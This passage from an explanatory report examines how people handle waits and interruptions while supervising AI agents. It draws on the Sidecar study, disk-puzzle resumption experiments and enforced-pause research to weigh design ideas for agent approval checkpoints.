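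Neither leaving nor watching worked very well. People who left often stayed away longer than they intended. People who watched felt they were wasting time and often couldn't follow what the agent was doing. One of them regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. They also couldn't plan around the wait, because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

A short wait leaves little time for other work, as the illustrative figures from the 60-minute run show. Suppose the developer goes back to her document for 75 seconds. She needs 30 seconds to resume writing, and later 19 seconds to resume the agent's task and about 8 to read what it did, so she gains less than 20 seconds of useful work. If the agent runs for 25 minutes, she needs longer to resume its task (about 49 seconds) and to read what it did (two and a half minutes), but she still gains about 21 minutes.

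Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab, to make short waits more useful. A second AI model processes the agent's conversation, reasoning and output as the agent works. The panel lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask questions there or draft the next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

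Sixteen people then worked on two tasks for about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. The ratings below are medians.

| Result | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
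| Attention felt fragmented (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress during the wait (1–7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The higher mental demand is a drawback. Participants liked some of the extra thinking, but they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One described a "loop" in which a new suggestion appeared while they were still following up the last one. Some of the effort may have come from learning an unfamiliar tool in a short session. Novelty may also have inflated the benefits, since five participants said it was a reason they were engaged.

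Sidecar is the only measure in this section that researchers have tested with working agents, and they didn't time resumption lag or study approval requests. Time in other tabs is a poor substitute for timing the lag, because someone can leave for a minute and resume at once. It also misses some distractions, such as when one participant used a phone with the agent's tab open. Still, people who leave less often have fewer returns to make, so Sidecar probably reduced total resumption time, even if each return took as long as before.

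Six participants used Sidecar's suggestions to find unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. As with early checkpoints, catching a mistake at that stage could matter more to a reviewer than saving a few seconds of lag, and it would also leave her less to catch up on at the end.

Pu and colleagues argue that leaving a running agent differs from an ordinary interruption. The agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment, so people keep monitoring it while they do something else. Six participants described having to break off a side task to return to the agent. Resumption lag doesn't include this disruption, because it happens before the person finally returns to the agent's task.

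A reliable estimate of the wait would help people decide whether to leave, and participants repeatedly asked for one. Pu and colleagues tried to predict each wait's length from its first moments with an AI model, but the predictions tended to overestimate it and weren't accurate enough to use.

If the developer stayed with the agent for a 25-minute run, she would have no time left for her document. Sidecar's list of decisions might still help her catch up when she returns, as ParallelPilot's session logs were meant to do, but nobody has tested Sidecar with people returning from a long absence.

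### What the screen shows on return

Preparation helps less if the cues have changed by the time someone returns. In another disk-puzzle experiment, Hodgetts and Jones rearranged the colors of the disks during some interruptions and changed the target picture to match, so the students' planned moves still solved the puzzle. The next move took 5.7 seconds with the new colors and 4.8 with the old ones.

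Hodgetts and Jones found that changing the pegs from black to gray, unlike some other changes, did not lengthen the lag. The students had used the colors of the disks to plan their moves, but the color of the pegs did not affect the solution. In a final experiment, a three-second pause before the interruption helped students resume faster only if the disks kept their colors.

Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that students may have spent the extra time checking whether their plan still worked. That check was unnecessary in the puzzle, but it's essential at an approval checkpoint because the agent may have changed something that matters. A tool should therefore show what has changed, even if that makes the return feel less familiar. It could keep the reviewer's original request where she last saw it and mark what is new. The puzzle results make this design reasonable, but nobody has tested it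 with reviewers.

Cane and colleagues found that readers resumed much more easily when a visual cue showed where they had stopped. Jones, Gould and Cox (2012) found in *Snookered by an interruption?* that reminders of the previous action and reminders of the next one reduced errors about equally in a routine task.

An approval request already shows the next action, so a reminder of the previous one might be more useful at a checkpoint than in a routine task. If the web-shop request said "copying script written, not yet run", the developer would be less likely to assume that the old dates were safe. The organized approval screen tested by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to this, but its users hadn't been away from the task, so the study can't show whether such reminders shorten the lag.

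### Pausing before the answer

A shorter lag isn't always an improvement. In *Recovering from an interruption* (2013), Brumby and colleagues interrupted people with mental arithmetic while they were entering data. When a mistake delayed participants longer, they resumed more slowly and made fewer mistakes. In a second experiment, the software locked participants out for 10 seconds after each interruption, which also reduced errors.

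People who can choose when to resume a task may not need a fixed delay first. In *EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task Resumption After Interruptions*, participants with this choice responded in a visual memory task about as quickly as they did without an interruption. Those response times may leave out the time people took to get ready, so the total time saved is uncertain. Reviewers who open a request when they are ready already have this choice.

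A forced pause much shorter than 10 seconds can also help people catch errors. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) asked 33 students to copy six-digit numbers and check them before confirming. The software secretly swapped two digits in some of the numbers. Students corrected 34% of these errors when they could confirm immediately, 62% when they had to wait three seconds and 65% when they had to wait six. Nearly all the benefit came from the first three seconds. However, these students were checking what they had just typed, not returning from an interruption.

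They also had little else to do in the laboratory, and nobody switched windows during a pause. Gould and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 202 people, who used their own computers and had to wait between zero and ten seconds. Longer pauses led people to switch to other activities, which made the pauses less effective.

A reviewer with two other agents waiting may switch to one of them during a ten-second pause, and then she has to resume the first task again. She is less likely to leave during a three-second pause, but over 60 requests those pauses would still add three minutes. A tool could pause only for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a column.

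For the pause to help, the developer also needs something to check. The students Gould and colleagues tested had the correct number beside them, but the fact about the warehouse appears nowhere on her screen. Three seconds might be enough for her to remember it, but no one has tested enforced pauses on agent approvals.
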